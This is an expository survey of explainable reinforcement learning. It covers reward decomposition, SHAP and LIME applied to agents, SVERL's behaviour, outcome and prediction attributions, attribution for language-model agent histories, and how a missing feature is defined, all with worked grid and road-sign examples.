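Reward decomposition asks the most of a task's designer. An ordinary Q-value lumps together everything good and bad that an agent expects from an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves. Its Q-values don't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash. To keep such reasons apart, the designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful parts *c*, and the agent learns a separate Q for each part:

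R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

The reward in the grid task has three natural parts: −1 for every move, +10 for the goal and −10 for the pit. At (2, 2), the robot prefers going right to going down for these reasons:

| Part of the reward | Q of going right | Q of going down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | −2 | −1 | −1 |
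| Goal | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Pit | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | 8 | −11 | +19 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Going right takes one more move, but it leads to the goal and avoids the pit.

This list gets long when the reward has many parts, as in the video game Dota 2, where it has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages of the chosen action that together outweigh all its disadvantages. The robot's only disadvantage is 1, so a single advantage of 10 is enough. The goal and the pit are tied, and the method breaks ties alphabetically, so it lists the goal. It then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage was necessary, which here is the extra move. The result is correct and short, but someone who reads only this version won't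 learn that the pit mattered just as much.

The values for each part are trustworthy only if the agent learns them in the right way. An earlier algorithm called HRA updates each part as if the others didn't exist:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

In the grid, the "moves" part has its highest value when the episode ends soonest, and the quickest way to end an episode is to fall into the pit. If the robot goes up from the start, it can reach the pit in three moves, so this part's value is −3. The "goal" part has a value of 10, because the robot can also reach the goal. HRA's total is 7, which is higher than the best possible return of 6, because it adds values from two routes that the robot can't take in the same episode.

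Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different update. It first finds a⁺, the action with the highest total at the next state, and then uses that action for every part:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Each part provably converges to its correct value under the best policy when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold.

They also compared the algorithms on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the correct values. Their own algorithm found the best policy, and its values for each part were almost exactly right. The HRA agent stopped next to the treasure and kept driving into a wall until the episode ended. The decomposition showed that it did this because it predicted extra gold from every action except the one that would take the treasure and end the episode. The explanation found a fault, but the fault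 came from a training method that makes decomposed values unreliable. Septon and colleagues later trained their own agents with HRA. They checked that HRA learned about as well as ordinary training in the driving task, but that doesn't test whether the values for each part were right.

How much work the designer has to do depends on the task. Lunar Lander, a common test in which an agent lands a small spacecraft, has a reward that is easy to split. As *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) sets out, the reward for each step before the last is the change in

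−100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × (number of legs touching the ground)

minus 0.30 if the main engine fires or 0.03 if a side engine does. Suppose the main engine fires, the distance to the landing pad falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the speed falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and the tilt grows from 0.10 to 0.11. The agent earns 1 for distance, 3 for speed, −1 for tilt and −0.3 for fuel. An ordinary agent receives only the sum, 2.7. Juozapaitis and colleagues had to modify the simulator slightly to pass on the parts separately, and ended up with eight, including the bonus for landing and the penalty for crashing.

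Go is at the other extreme because, if the only reward is for winning, the reward has only one part and decomposing it returns the ordinary Q-value. A designer could add parts, such as a reward for capturing stones, but the agent would then be learning a different task.

When a reward does have parts, comparing their sizes cannot replace learning a separate Q-function for each. In the Pac-Man game that Septon and colleagues used, a normal pill is worth 1, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost between 20 and 160. An agent trained on these rewards still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

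Some of the requirements can be relaxed. Each Q_c is defined for any fixed policy, so a developer with a simulator could estimate it for a finished PPO agent in the same way as an ordinary Q-value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits expected rewards by time. For the robot's first move up, this would show a penalty of 1 at each of the next four steps and the goal's reward of 10 at the fourth. These changes reduce what the method needs from the agent, but somebody still has to supply the named parts.

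Software may also be able to split a reward function into named parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the function's code and a short description of the system, and tells it to rewrite the code so that it outputs each part separately with a name. This saves the designer work if the code already contains meaningful terms. Learning the parts from experience is harder. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or made the agent perform worse. A person also has to work out what each learned part rewards before naming it.

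### Whether reinforcement learning lacks a counterpart to LIME and SHAP

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, blame the small number of articles on explaining agents on three features of reinforcement learning: delayed rewards, the difficulty of telling which action earned them, and data that aren't independent draws from one distribution. It is tempting to turn this into an argument that the field has no equivalent of LIME and SHAP:

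1. LIME and SHAP are general because they need only a model's inputs and outputs.
2. Reinforcement learning has delayed rewards, uncertain credit for actions and dependent data, unlike the supervised learning that produces classifiers.
3. Methods made for classifiers therefore don't work on agents.
4. Methods made for agents each depend on a particular algorithm, kind of observation or reward.
5. So reinforcement learning has no counterpart to LIME and SHAP.

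Explanation methods built for classifiers can also work on agents. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats the choice of an action as a classification task and runs LIME's standard Python program on the policy, producing an explanation for each available action. Saulières lists 13 works that use SHAP to explain single actions and three that use LIME, on tasks including traffic lights and heating systems. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) also found that both methods are widely used in research on agents.

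The inference fails because it relies on difficulties that arise mostly during learning. For example, the training algorithm has to work out which of a hundred moves deserves credit for a win. After training, LIME and Kernel SHAP can query the policy like any other function.

Being able to run a method on a policy doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete and neglected the agent's performance. Delayed rewards and dependent data also matter, because an attribution for the current action leaves out its later consequences, and any average of attributions depends on which states the agent visits.

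A weaker conclusion still holds. Reinforcement learning has a general way to attribute single actions to features, using LIME and SHAP, but no equally general and accepted way to explain a whole policy. Six of the works that Saulières lists do use SHAP for whole policies, typically by calculating attributions for every state in one or more episodes and plotting them over time, but the reader still has to work out the policy from the plot.

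LIME and SHAP are local methods, and their global versions only pick out examples or rank features by importance. Neither gives a readable account of a whole classifier, so a developer who wants a readable account of an agent's whole policy is setting a higher standard than LIME and SHAP meet for classifiers.

### Whether an explanation needs words that belong to the task

A more serious objection is that full task-independence is impossible. An explanation has to use concepts that its audience understands, and Krajna and colleagues point out that what counts as an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Their example is a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. A listener who knows where he lives needs to be told what the incinerator's particles do to the lungs, while one who already knows about the particles needs to be told where he lives. Similarly,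 an explanation of a driving agent needs words such as "lane" and "speed", which are no use in Pac-Man. No method can contain the right words for every future task, so a person has to supply them each time.

SymbXRL fits this argument. Its users decide what they want to explain, then define symbols for the relevant variables. For example, "inc(users, Q4)" stands for a large increase in the number of connected users, where Q4 is the highest of four size bands, and "toHigh(interf)" means interference has become high. The software translates recorded states and actions into these symbols, counts how often they occur together, and draws a graph of which actions follow which.

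Duttagupta and colleagues tried this on two agents, one that divides a network's capacity between three kinds of traffic and one that schedules users on an antenna system. The procedure was the same for both, but the symbols differed, and the researchers call the choice of symbols "use-case specific". They also used the symbols to replace some of an agent's actions with better ones from its own past, and the median cumulative reward rose by 12%. They acknowledge that sorting numbers into bands can lose detail.

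The vocabulary argument, if sound, also applies to LIME and SHAP. Yet the same SHAP program can explain a loan decision and a medical diagnosis, because it takes the column names as input. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) reports that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted model-agnostic methods to have "representation flexibility", meaning that the terms of an explanation can differ from the model's own inputs. A method for agents could likewise keep one procedure and accept a new vocabulary for each task. It would then be task-independent by the definition above, though not by a stricter one that forbids any human input. The practical issue is how much work it takes to supply the vocabulary, which varies greatly.

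CartPole is a simple test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The environment's designer chose these variables, and they are all an explainer needs, so CausalXRL used them unchanged. Its model predicted the agent's action correctly 91.4% of the time. An ordinary decision tree was correct 94.1% of the time, so with only four variables there was no need for a more elaborate method.

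Named features don't make an explanation understandable when there are thousands of them. MicroRTS is a strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid with 27 features per square, or 6,912 in total. Each feature has a clear meaning, such as the type of unit in a particular square, but nobody could follow an explanation that used them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore had experts choose a few strategic variables, such as the number of barracks or enemy workers.

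For each pair of variables in recorded games, CausalXRL then fits a statistical model of how one variable affects later changes in the other while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. On a smaller version of the game with 14 variables, the resulting model predicted actions with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree.

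In a small study with eight experienced players, those who could see the graph for a given situation correctly answered all eight questions about what would happen next. Those who had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states answered four of eight correctly. The numbers are too small to show which method is better in general. It is also somewhat unclear what the graph explains. An arrow from barracks to light units may reflect the agent's strategy, but it also reflects a rule of the game, since players produce those units in barracks. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on experts' variables and the difficulty of scaling to hundreds of variables as limitations.

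When an agent sees a game's screen, its features are pixels, which have no useful names. Saliency maps avoid this problem by showing the important region and letting the viewer recognise a ghost or a pill. The same program works on any game, so the designer doesn't have to define a vocabulary for each one. But because only the viewer names the objects, it is hard to combine local explanations into a global one. A pixel may show a ghost in one frame and a wall in the next, so its average importance over many frames has no clear meaning.

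Averages make sense again if the features are objects. In work that Saulières describes, Iyer and colleagues hid whole objects on the Ms. Pac-Man screen instead of patches of pixels. This let them say that the agent's move to the right depended on the pills in that direction. However, someone must first build or train a system that finds the objects. Software can also search for useful concepts automatically, but Zhang and colleagues report that people still have to group, prune and align the results.

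Language-model agents use a language model to choose actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Their state is a long text that contains the user's request, retrieved memories, the results of earlier actions and the model's own notes. It is difficult to decide which pieces of this text to treat as features, even though a state that already consists of words seems like an ideal case for explanation.

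Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first divide the history into components, each of which is one observation or one action, and label it by type (user message, thought, tool call, observation or memory). They reveal the components to the model in order and measure how much each one raises the probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

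gain of component *i* = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

If a memory raises the probability of a refund from 0.02 to 0.6, its gain is log 30, or about 3.4. The second stage divides the components with the largest gains into sentences. Each sentence gets a score with two terms:

drop = log p(action | everything so far) − log p(action | everything except the sentence)

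hold = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | everything so far)

The drop is large if the sentence is necessary, and the hold is large if it is sufficient. Adding the two cancels out "everything so far", so the score compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything except the sentence. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

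In one test, a customer asked about a delayed delivery and the agent issued a refund. The method traced this to a memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. In another, an agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had been worth the money. These explanations are plausible and useful, but the evidence consists of eight histories that the researchers constructed for the tests.

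The order of the history also affects the gains. If two memories contain the same information, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all orders, but that takes many more runs of the model. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) identifies heavy computation as a general problem for methods with limited access to the model, because they usually change the input repeatedly or have another language model read the whole history.

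The same paper argues that a single ranking of components isn't enough, because auditors ask different questions. One may want to know which company policy justified a refund, and another where the agent found the amount. The paper's method therefore takes the auditor's question, in ordinary language, as an input. This is a modest version of the vocabulary argument, because a person has to say what kind of answer would help even when the state is already readable. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that there was no consistent way to compare these methods across different behaviours and kinds of history, and offers a benchmark for doing so.

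Features are easier to choose when they are the agent's tools, which already have names. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and calculates a Shapley value for each tool from how the response changes. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it works with any language model, and it samples subsets at random instead of testing them all. The values explain a single response, but they could be averaged across episodes because the same tools are usually available in each.

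Sentences can't be averaged in this way, since the memory about refunds may never appear again. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead uses 12 numerical features that exist in every episode, such as the number of steps. It trains a model to predict from them whether the agent will succeed, then uses Tree SHAP to attribute the prediction to the features. None of these methods comes closer to full task-independence, because the features are the same for every task. But the attributions explain predicted success and not the agent's choices, and a step count can't express that an agent issued a refund because of a memory.

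## What is explained: the action, the return or the predicted return

SHAP divides a single number among the features, but a trained agent produces several. Its policy outputs a probability for each action or, if the actions are continuous, a value such as a turning speed. Its network may also estimate the expected return, as V or Q, and the agent earns an actual return when it acts. A feature can strongly affect one of these numbers and have no effect on another, so anyone who runs SHAP on an agent has to choose which one to explain.

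### Early uses of SHAP on agents

Most early users of SHAP on agents focused on one application and explained whatever number the agent's network produced. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a policy-gradient agent on real traffic data to control the lights at a roundabout by choosing among 11 phases (combinations of red and green lights). They used SHAP to estimate how the road detectors affected the chosen phase, and reported meaningful explanations in terms of traffic volumes and how full the lanes were.

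Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, also applied SHAP to an agent that controls traffic lights, but theirs learned by deep Q-learning. They say their approach explains the impact of each feature on each action, but such an agent outputs a Q-value for each action, not a probability. The two traffic studies therefore explained different quantities, though both describe the result as an explanation of the agent's choices.

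Other agents have several outputs. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to an agent that docks a ship. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, describe a docking agent that observes nine features, including the ship's speed and its distance from the berth. The agent has five outputs, which set the force of each of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. SHAP must explain each output separately, so a full explanation of one moment contains 45 attributions. Gjærum and colleagues add that SHAP can be too slow to use on a robot in real time.

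*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) explains a drone's decisions in more detail. The drone sees a depth image and six numbers, such as its distance from the goal and the angle between its heading and the goal. Its policy sets a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning speed. The paper compares each decision with the one the policy makes in a reference situation, where the drone has just taken off 70 metres from the goal, isn't moving and has no obstacle in view. The policy then commands a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second, almost no climb and a slight turn to the right.

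They describe three moments from one simulated flight. At the start, the drone's action was "slow down, keep altitude and turn right", and the attributions pointed to the angle to the goal. The drone had only just set off, so "slow down" here means that the commanded speed was below 3.71 metres per second, not that the drone lost speed. At step 53, the action was to slow down, climb and turn right, mainly because of features in the image, and a heat map of the attributions highlighted the edge of a rock. At step 89, the drone turned left, again because of the image.

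He and colleagues also pooled 2,858 steps from 20 flights. The angle to the goal was the most important feature for turning, and its attribution rose with the angle, as expected of a drone that steers towards its goal. They acknowledge that some explanations didn't make sense, and blame the policy, which reached the goal in only about 75% of test flights. The charts alone can't confirm this, because a bad explanation could also produce a strange attribution.

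Engineers still use SHAP in this way. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies it to an agent that runs industrial air compressors. One chart shows average attributions over many inputs, another plots each feature's attribution against the feature's value, and a third shows the attributions for single decisions.

These charts show which inputs changed a command or an estimate, but not whether an input helped the agent do its job, which Beechey and colleagues consider perhaps the most important thing to explain about an agent.

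### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues worked out from first principles what Shapley values mean for an agent. They called their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Their extended version of 2025 separates three things that one might want to explain:

- behaviour, which is how the agent acts
- outcomes, which are the consequences of its actions, here the expected return
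- predictions, which are estimates of those outcomes, made by the agent or by an observer.

The action, the return and the predicted return each have their own characteristic function. Let C be the set of known features and s_C their values in state *s*. All three functions use p(s′ | s_C), the probability that the agent is in state s′ given those values. This is the occupancy distribution restricted to states that share the values s_C. Using it is one of several ways to fill in unknown features.

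For behaviour, the characteristic function is the expected probability of the action:

v_behaviour(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

If the actions are continuous, the policy's average action replaces the probability.

For outcomes, the agent has to act on its partial knowledge. Whenever it is in state *s*, it chooses actions with the probabilities given by v_behaviour(C). In every other state it sees all the features and follows its usual policy. The characteristic function is the return it then earns:

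v_outcome(C) = expected return from *s* when the agent knows only C in *s*

For predictions, the agent's behaviour never changes. The function averages the value estimates V̂ over the states that the agent might be in:

v_prediction(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) V̂(s′)

The same Shapley formula applies to the action, the return and the predicted return. Only explaining the return requires working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) note in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that calculating this explanation exactly requires a separate expected return for every pair of state and feature set.

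Beechey and colleagues illustrate explanations of the action, the return and the predicted return with a self-driving car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each move has a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route. Turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the episode with a return of −1.

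| Junction and number explained | Both features known | Neither known | Attribution to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| First: return earned | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First: return predicted | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second: return earned | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Second: return predicted | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

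Direction and distance get equal attributions throughout because either one is enough to identify the junction. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, since both turns are equally good. The sign lowers the predicted return because it shows that the car is at the junction farther from the goal. Its attribution is therefore positive for the action, zero for the return and negative for the predicted return, and all three are correct.

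A wrong turn at the second junction lowers the return from 9 to −1. Without the sign, the car would turn each way half the time, for an average return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The sign adds the other 5, which is divided between the two features.

### Two games in which value attributions mislead

It is natural to read attributions for a value function as contributions to performance. Beechey and colleagues use a very small task, Gridworld-A, to show why this is a mistake. The agent starts in one of two squares in the bottom row, and the goal lies two moves to the north. The rewards are the same as in the road-sign example. The four squares where the agent can be are:

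| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | state 3, Q of going north = 9 | state 4, Q of going north = 9 |
| y = 1 | state 1, Q of going north = 8 | state 2, Q of going north = 8 |

The best action is north in every square, so an agent that knew neither coordinate would act the same way and get the same return. But the Shapley values of Q for going north from state 1 are −0.5 for y and 0 for x. With neither coordinate known, the four squares are equally likely and the average Q is 8.5. Learning y first lowers the average to 8. Learning x first leaves it at 8.5, because states 1 and 3 have values of 8 and 9, and learning y then lowers it to 8. In both orders, y changes the average by −0.5 and x doesn't change it.

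The agent earns a return of 8 from state 1 whatever it knows, so both attributions for the actual return are 0. The −0.5 for the y coordinate means that a forecaster who learns that the agent is in the bottom row should lower the predicted return by 0.5. It does not mean that knowing the y coordinate makes the agent perform worse, and hiding the coordinate from the agent would not change its return.

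Tic-tac-toe produces the opposite error. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. The nine state features are the squares, each of which holds an X, an O or nothing. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two squares in a line and the agent must block the third or lose. Those two squares should matter, but this agent always draws, so its value function is 0 in every state and all nine squares receive an attribution of 0.

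The outcome attributions are highest for the opponent's two squares. If the agent couldn't see them, it would sometimes lose by failing to block. The value function doesn't reflect this because it predicts the outcome for an agent that sees the whole board when it moves.

Both games are extreme cases, since one has a constant policy and the other a constant value function. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are uncommon. They therefore also compared the two kinds of attribution in all 80 states of a randomly constructed grid, and still found differences.

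### When a feature affects the action but not the return

The road sign example showed that a feature can change an action without changing the return. A feature can also affect both by different amounts. In another small grid, Gridworld-C, Beechey and colleagues found a state in which x contributed more than y to the probability of the best action, north. But x and y contributed equally to performance, because knowing x also made the worst action more likely. Attributions for the best action alone can't show this, because how much return a mistake loses depends on which wrong action the agent takes.

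Knowing more can even make an agent perform worse. In a task where a taxi must collect a passenger, knowing the passenger's destination contributed negatively to performance before pickup. An agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive to the destination first.

Beechey and colleagues also explain a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. The agent guesses AA when the board is empty, so the features that show the board is empty get large positive attributions for behaviour. They get large negative attributions for the prediction, because more guesses lie ahead, and none for the outcome, because any first guess would do equally well.

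The clue then shows that one letter is in the right place. It gets a large positive attribution for both the next guess and the outcome, because it narrows down the possible codes. But it gets a large negative attribution for the prediction, because a clue of 1 leaves two possible codes, AB and BA, while a clue of 0 would have left only BB.

People can easily invent a reason for an attribution after seeing it. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares with mines under them contributed negatively to the outcome, perhaps because observing these squares makes the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating each square's contribution to the probability that the agent opens it, and the results supported the explanation. In their 2023 taxi example, however, they accidentally swapped the attributions for the taxi's x and y coordinates and still gave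 a plausible-sounding reason for the wrong result. They corrected the error in the extended version.

### Were the earlier explanations wrong?

The verdict of Beechey and colleagues in 2023, that earlier uses of Shapley values were "incorrect or incomplete", rests on this argument:

1. A Shapley value explains only the quantity that its characteristic function measures.
2. For a value function, this quantity is the predicted return of an agent that still sees every feature when it acts.
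3. Knowing a feature can change the return that the agent earns only by changing what it does.
4. Attributions for a value function therefore don't measure contributions to behaviour or performance.
5. For a policy, the quantity is an action or its probability, and a feature can change the action without changing the return.
6. Attributions for a policy therefore don't measure contributions to performance either.
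7. Earlier work ran SHAP on a policy or on a value function.
8. So earlier work didn't explain performance, and where people read value attributions as explanations of behaviour or performance, they were wrong.

I think most readers would grant that the argument is sound once premise 3 is read correctly, as a claim about knowledge of a feature and not the feature itself. The agent scores one point less from the bottom row of Gridworld-A than from the row above, because the goal is farther away, but knowing that it is in the bottom row does not lower its score.

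SHAP can still be useful for explaining value functions. If a drone's predicted return drops sharply, attributions for that prediction can help an operator understand what is bad about the situation. These attributions need careful interpretation because, as with conditional SHAP on a classifier, a feature can get credit for information that it merely accompanies. For example, the arrow on the first road sign got −0.25 only because the car sees a right-pointing arrow when it is far from the goal.

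Value attributions are less useful for explaining a choice between actions. If a full lane raises the Q-value of every traffic-light phase by the same amount, it gets a large attribution for each phase but has no effect on which one the agent picks. A simple remedy is to explain the difference between two Q-values. Suppose that going east in Gridworld-A either moves the agent one square or leaves it against the wall. The Q-value of going east is then one less than that of going north in all four squares. Because this difference is constant, both coordinates get an attribution of 0, and the misleading −0.5 disappears. This addresses the agent's choice but still doesn't explain the return.

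SHAP is easier to defend when it is applied to a policy. It shows which features moved the probability of an action, which is usually what someone wants to know when they ask why the car turned right. An outcome explanation would not help them, because it assigns zero to the road sign. Beechey and colleagues treat the earlier work more favourably in the extended version of 2025 than in the 2023 paper. They now regard most of the earlier uses as special cases of their own framework, with a different rule for unknown features. On this view, the drone's charts explain behaviour, and "turn right because of the angle to the goal" describes them correctly.

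The user must, however, specify which states supply the reference data, and Beechey and colleagues criticize Rizzo and colleagues for not doing so. It must also make sense to average the number being explained. If a program codes the actions up, right and down as 1, 2 and 3, the average of up and down is right, which is meaningless. Probabilities and continuous commands, such as a drone's speed, avoid this problem.

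A feature that plain SHAP identifies as moving the agent's action isn't necessarily one the agent needs. For example, a city can't use attributions for its traffic lights' next phase to work out which road detectors are worth repairing, because a detector may decide between two phases that are equally good for traffic. SVERL's outcome attributions for a single state aren't enough either, because they hide the feature only in that state, while a broken detector stays broken in every state. The city needs a global version of the calculation, which hides the feature in all states.

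To apply SHAP to a policy, a user needs only reference data and the ability to query the policy. To explain outcomes, the user must also be able to run the agent in its environment, or estimate in some other way what return it would get if it acted on less information. This requirement doesn't limit the method to one learning algorithm or task, but it may rule the method out for an agent whose only environment is a working power station.

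### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

SVERL's basic explanations each concern a single state, but people often want to understand an agent's habit. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that works well, except that it plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Each of these choices is fine on its own, so the explanation needs to address how often the agent plays the song. An explanation of the entire policy would be too broad, since most of what the recommender does is irrelevant here.

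Rachum and colleagues say that existing methods don't let a user specify a behaviour and ask for an explanation of it. They want a definition of behaviour with four properties. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, it recurs across episodes, it comes in degrees, and it is limited to certain situations or certain kinds of action. Their definition is a function that assigns a number to a policy:

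m(π) = how strongly policy π shows the behaviour

The user writes this function. For a car that follows others too closely, *m* could be the average probability that the policy does *not* slow down, over a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is near. For a robot with jerky movements, it could be the average squared difference between its consecutive commands. The function can also compare two actions. To ask why a car overtakes instead of staying in its lane, the user subtracts the probability of staying from the probability of overtaking in the same situation.

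These measures depend only on what the policy would do in the chosen situations, not on what happens afterwards. Rachum and colleagues see this as an advantage. Calculating *m* doesn't require running the agent through whole episodes, and if the policy is a neural network, one can usually calculate how *m* would change with each weight.

They propose three ways to explain a behaviour once someone has defined it, each adapted from an existing method:

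- **Training data.** Find the training records whose updates pushed *m* up or down the most.
- **Features.** Replace the return in SVERL's performance method with *m*, and calculate how much each feature contributes to the behaviour.
- **Changes to the policy.** Look for the smallest change that would bring *m* to a chosen level, such as from 0.7 to 0.1 for a behaviour that causes collisions, and examine where the new policy differs.

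The version with features can be applied to the robot from the three-by-three grid. Let *m* be the average probability that the robot goes right at (1, 2) and (2, 2), the two squares where it crosses the grid. It goes right in two of the four equally visited squares on its route, so *m* is 1/2 if it has neither its column nor its row as input. With only its column, it goes right with probability 1/2 at (1, 2) and 1 at (2, 2), so *m* is 3/4. With only its row, *m* is 2/3, because it goes right in two of the three squares it visits in that row. With both, *m* is 1. The Shapley values are therefore 7/24 (about 0.29) for the column and 5/24 (about 0.21) for the row.

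Calculating ordinary behaviour attributions at each of the two squares and averaging them gives the same figures, because Shapley values are linear. This holds for any measure that is a plain average of action probabilities. For these measures, the new definition doesn't create a new kind of attribution, but it does require the user to state which actions and situations the average should cover. Jerkiness, however, involves the square of a difference between two commands, so separate attributions for each command don't add up to it.

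Rachum and colleagues have not implemented any of the three methods, but they do show in a driving simulator that a behaviour can be defined and measured. The agent shares a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. It loses 1 point of reward for a collision and earns up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. In the first million steps of training, it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps the rate was 0.85. The agent then learned to drive faster, which caused more collisions but earned enough extra reward to offset the penalties.

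The measure of the tendency to collide uses six situations in which the agent had turned left, turned right or sped up and then crashed within two steps. Its value, *m*, is the average probability of the action that led to each crash, plotted over the course of training. Collisions were already known to have become more common because driving fast earned more reward than driving cautiously. The example therefore doesn't test whether any method could find the cause of a behaviour nobody understands. Six situations are also very few, and a policy that avoided all six crashes would score zero even if it crashed constantly elsewhere.

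Rachum and colleagues identify choosing the situations as the main difficulty. If the user defines overtaking as moving left when the next car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres will score misleadingly low. Some policies may never encounter the chosen situations, and their actions there may be arbitrary. Overtaking also takes several actions in the right order, since the car has to move left, speed up and then move back.

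## What it means for an agent not to know a feature

LIME and SHAP both compare a model's output with and without a feature. A trained policy can't run with part of its input missing, so someone has to decide what "without" means. That decision can change the explanation even when the agent and the situation stay the same.

Beechey and colleagues show this at the first junction of their road-sign example, where the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the car turns right. They imagine two cars, Agent A and Agent B. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B has also learned that 10 miles means a right turn, so it turns at random only if it sees neither the arrow nor the distance. The table gives each car's probability of turning right, followed by the Shapley values.

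| | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Attribution to direction | Attribution to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Seeing the arrow adds 0.5 to Agent A's probability whether or not it already knows the distance. For Agent B, whichever of the two it sees first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. The agents act identically whenever the whole sign is visible, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them drive. They also differ in how much direction contributes to the return at the second junction, where a wrong turn greatly reduces the return. Direction contributes all 5 points there for Agent A, but only 2.5 for Agent B.

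### Ways to leave a feature out

One could retrain the agent without the feature. Researchers first did this with classifiers, but every subset of features needs its own model, which is impractical when there are many features. A retrained agent that can't see its row may also be unable to tell a safe square from a dangerous one, and its training may never converge. Beechey and colleagues also point out that the new agent solves a different problem. If the original agent had learned a poor policy, a retrained one wouldn't show what the original would have done with less information.

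Another option is to replace the missing value with a special marker, but a network trained without the marker has not learned to treat it as "unknown". Beechey and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Wäldchen and colleagues trained networks with masked features. To keep learning stable, that study limited how many features could be missing at once, whereas Shapley values need every subset of features.

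A user can also substitute one fixed value, which Sarpong and Commey call a single reference. Similarly, He et al. compared each of their drone's decisions with the one it makes just after take-off.

The two most common choices average over many states instead. For an agent, these states come from p(s′), its occupancy distribution. The marginal characteristic function keeps the known values s_C and copies the missing ones from a randomly chosen state s′:

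v(C) = Σ p(s′) π(a | s_C combined with the other values of s′)

The conditional characteristic function, which SVERL uses, chooses only among states that already have the known values:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent. The features on the road signs are completely dependent, because the car sees a right arrow only with 10 miles and a left arrow only with 2 miles. Suppose the car's network follows the arrow and ignores the distance. If the only known feature is a distance of 10 miles, the marginal version pairs it with a left arrow half the time, so the car turns right with probability 0.5. This gives Agent A's attributions. The conditional version always pairs 10 miles with a right arrow, so the car always turns right, which gives Agent B's attributions.

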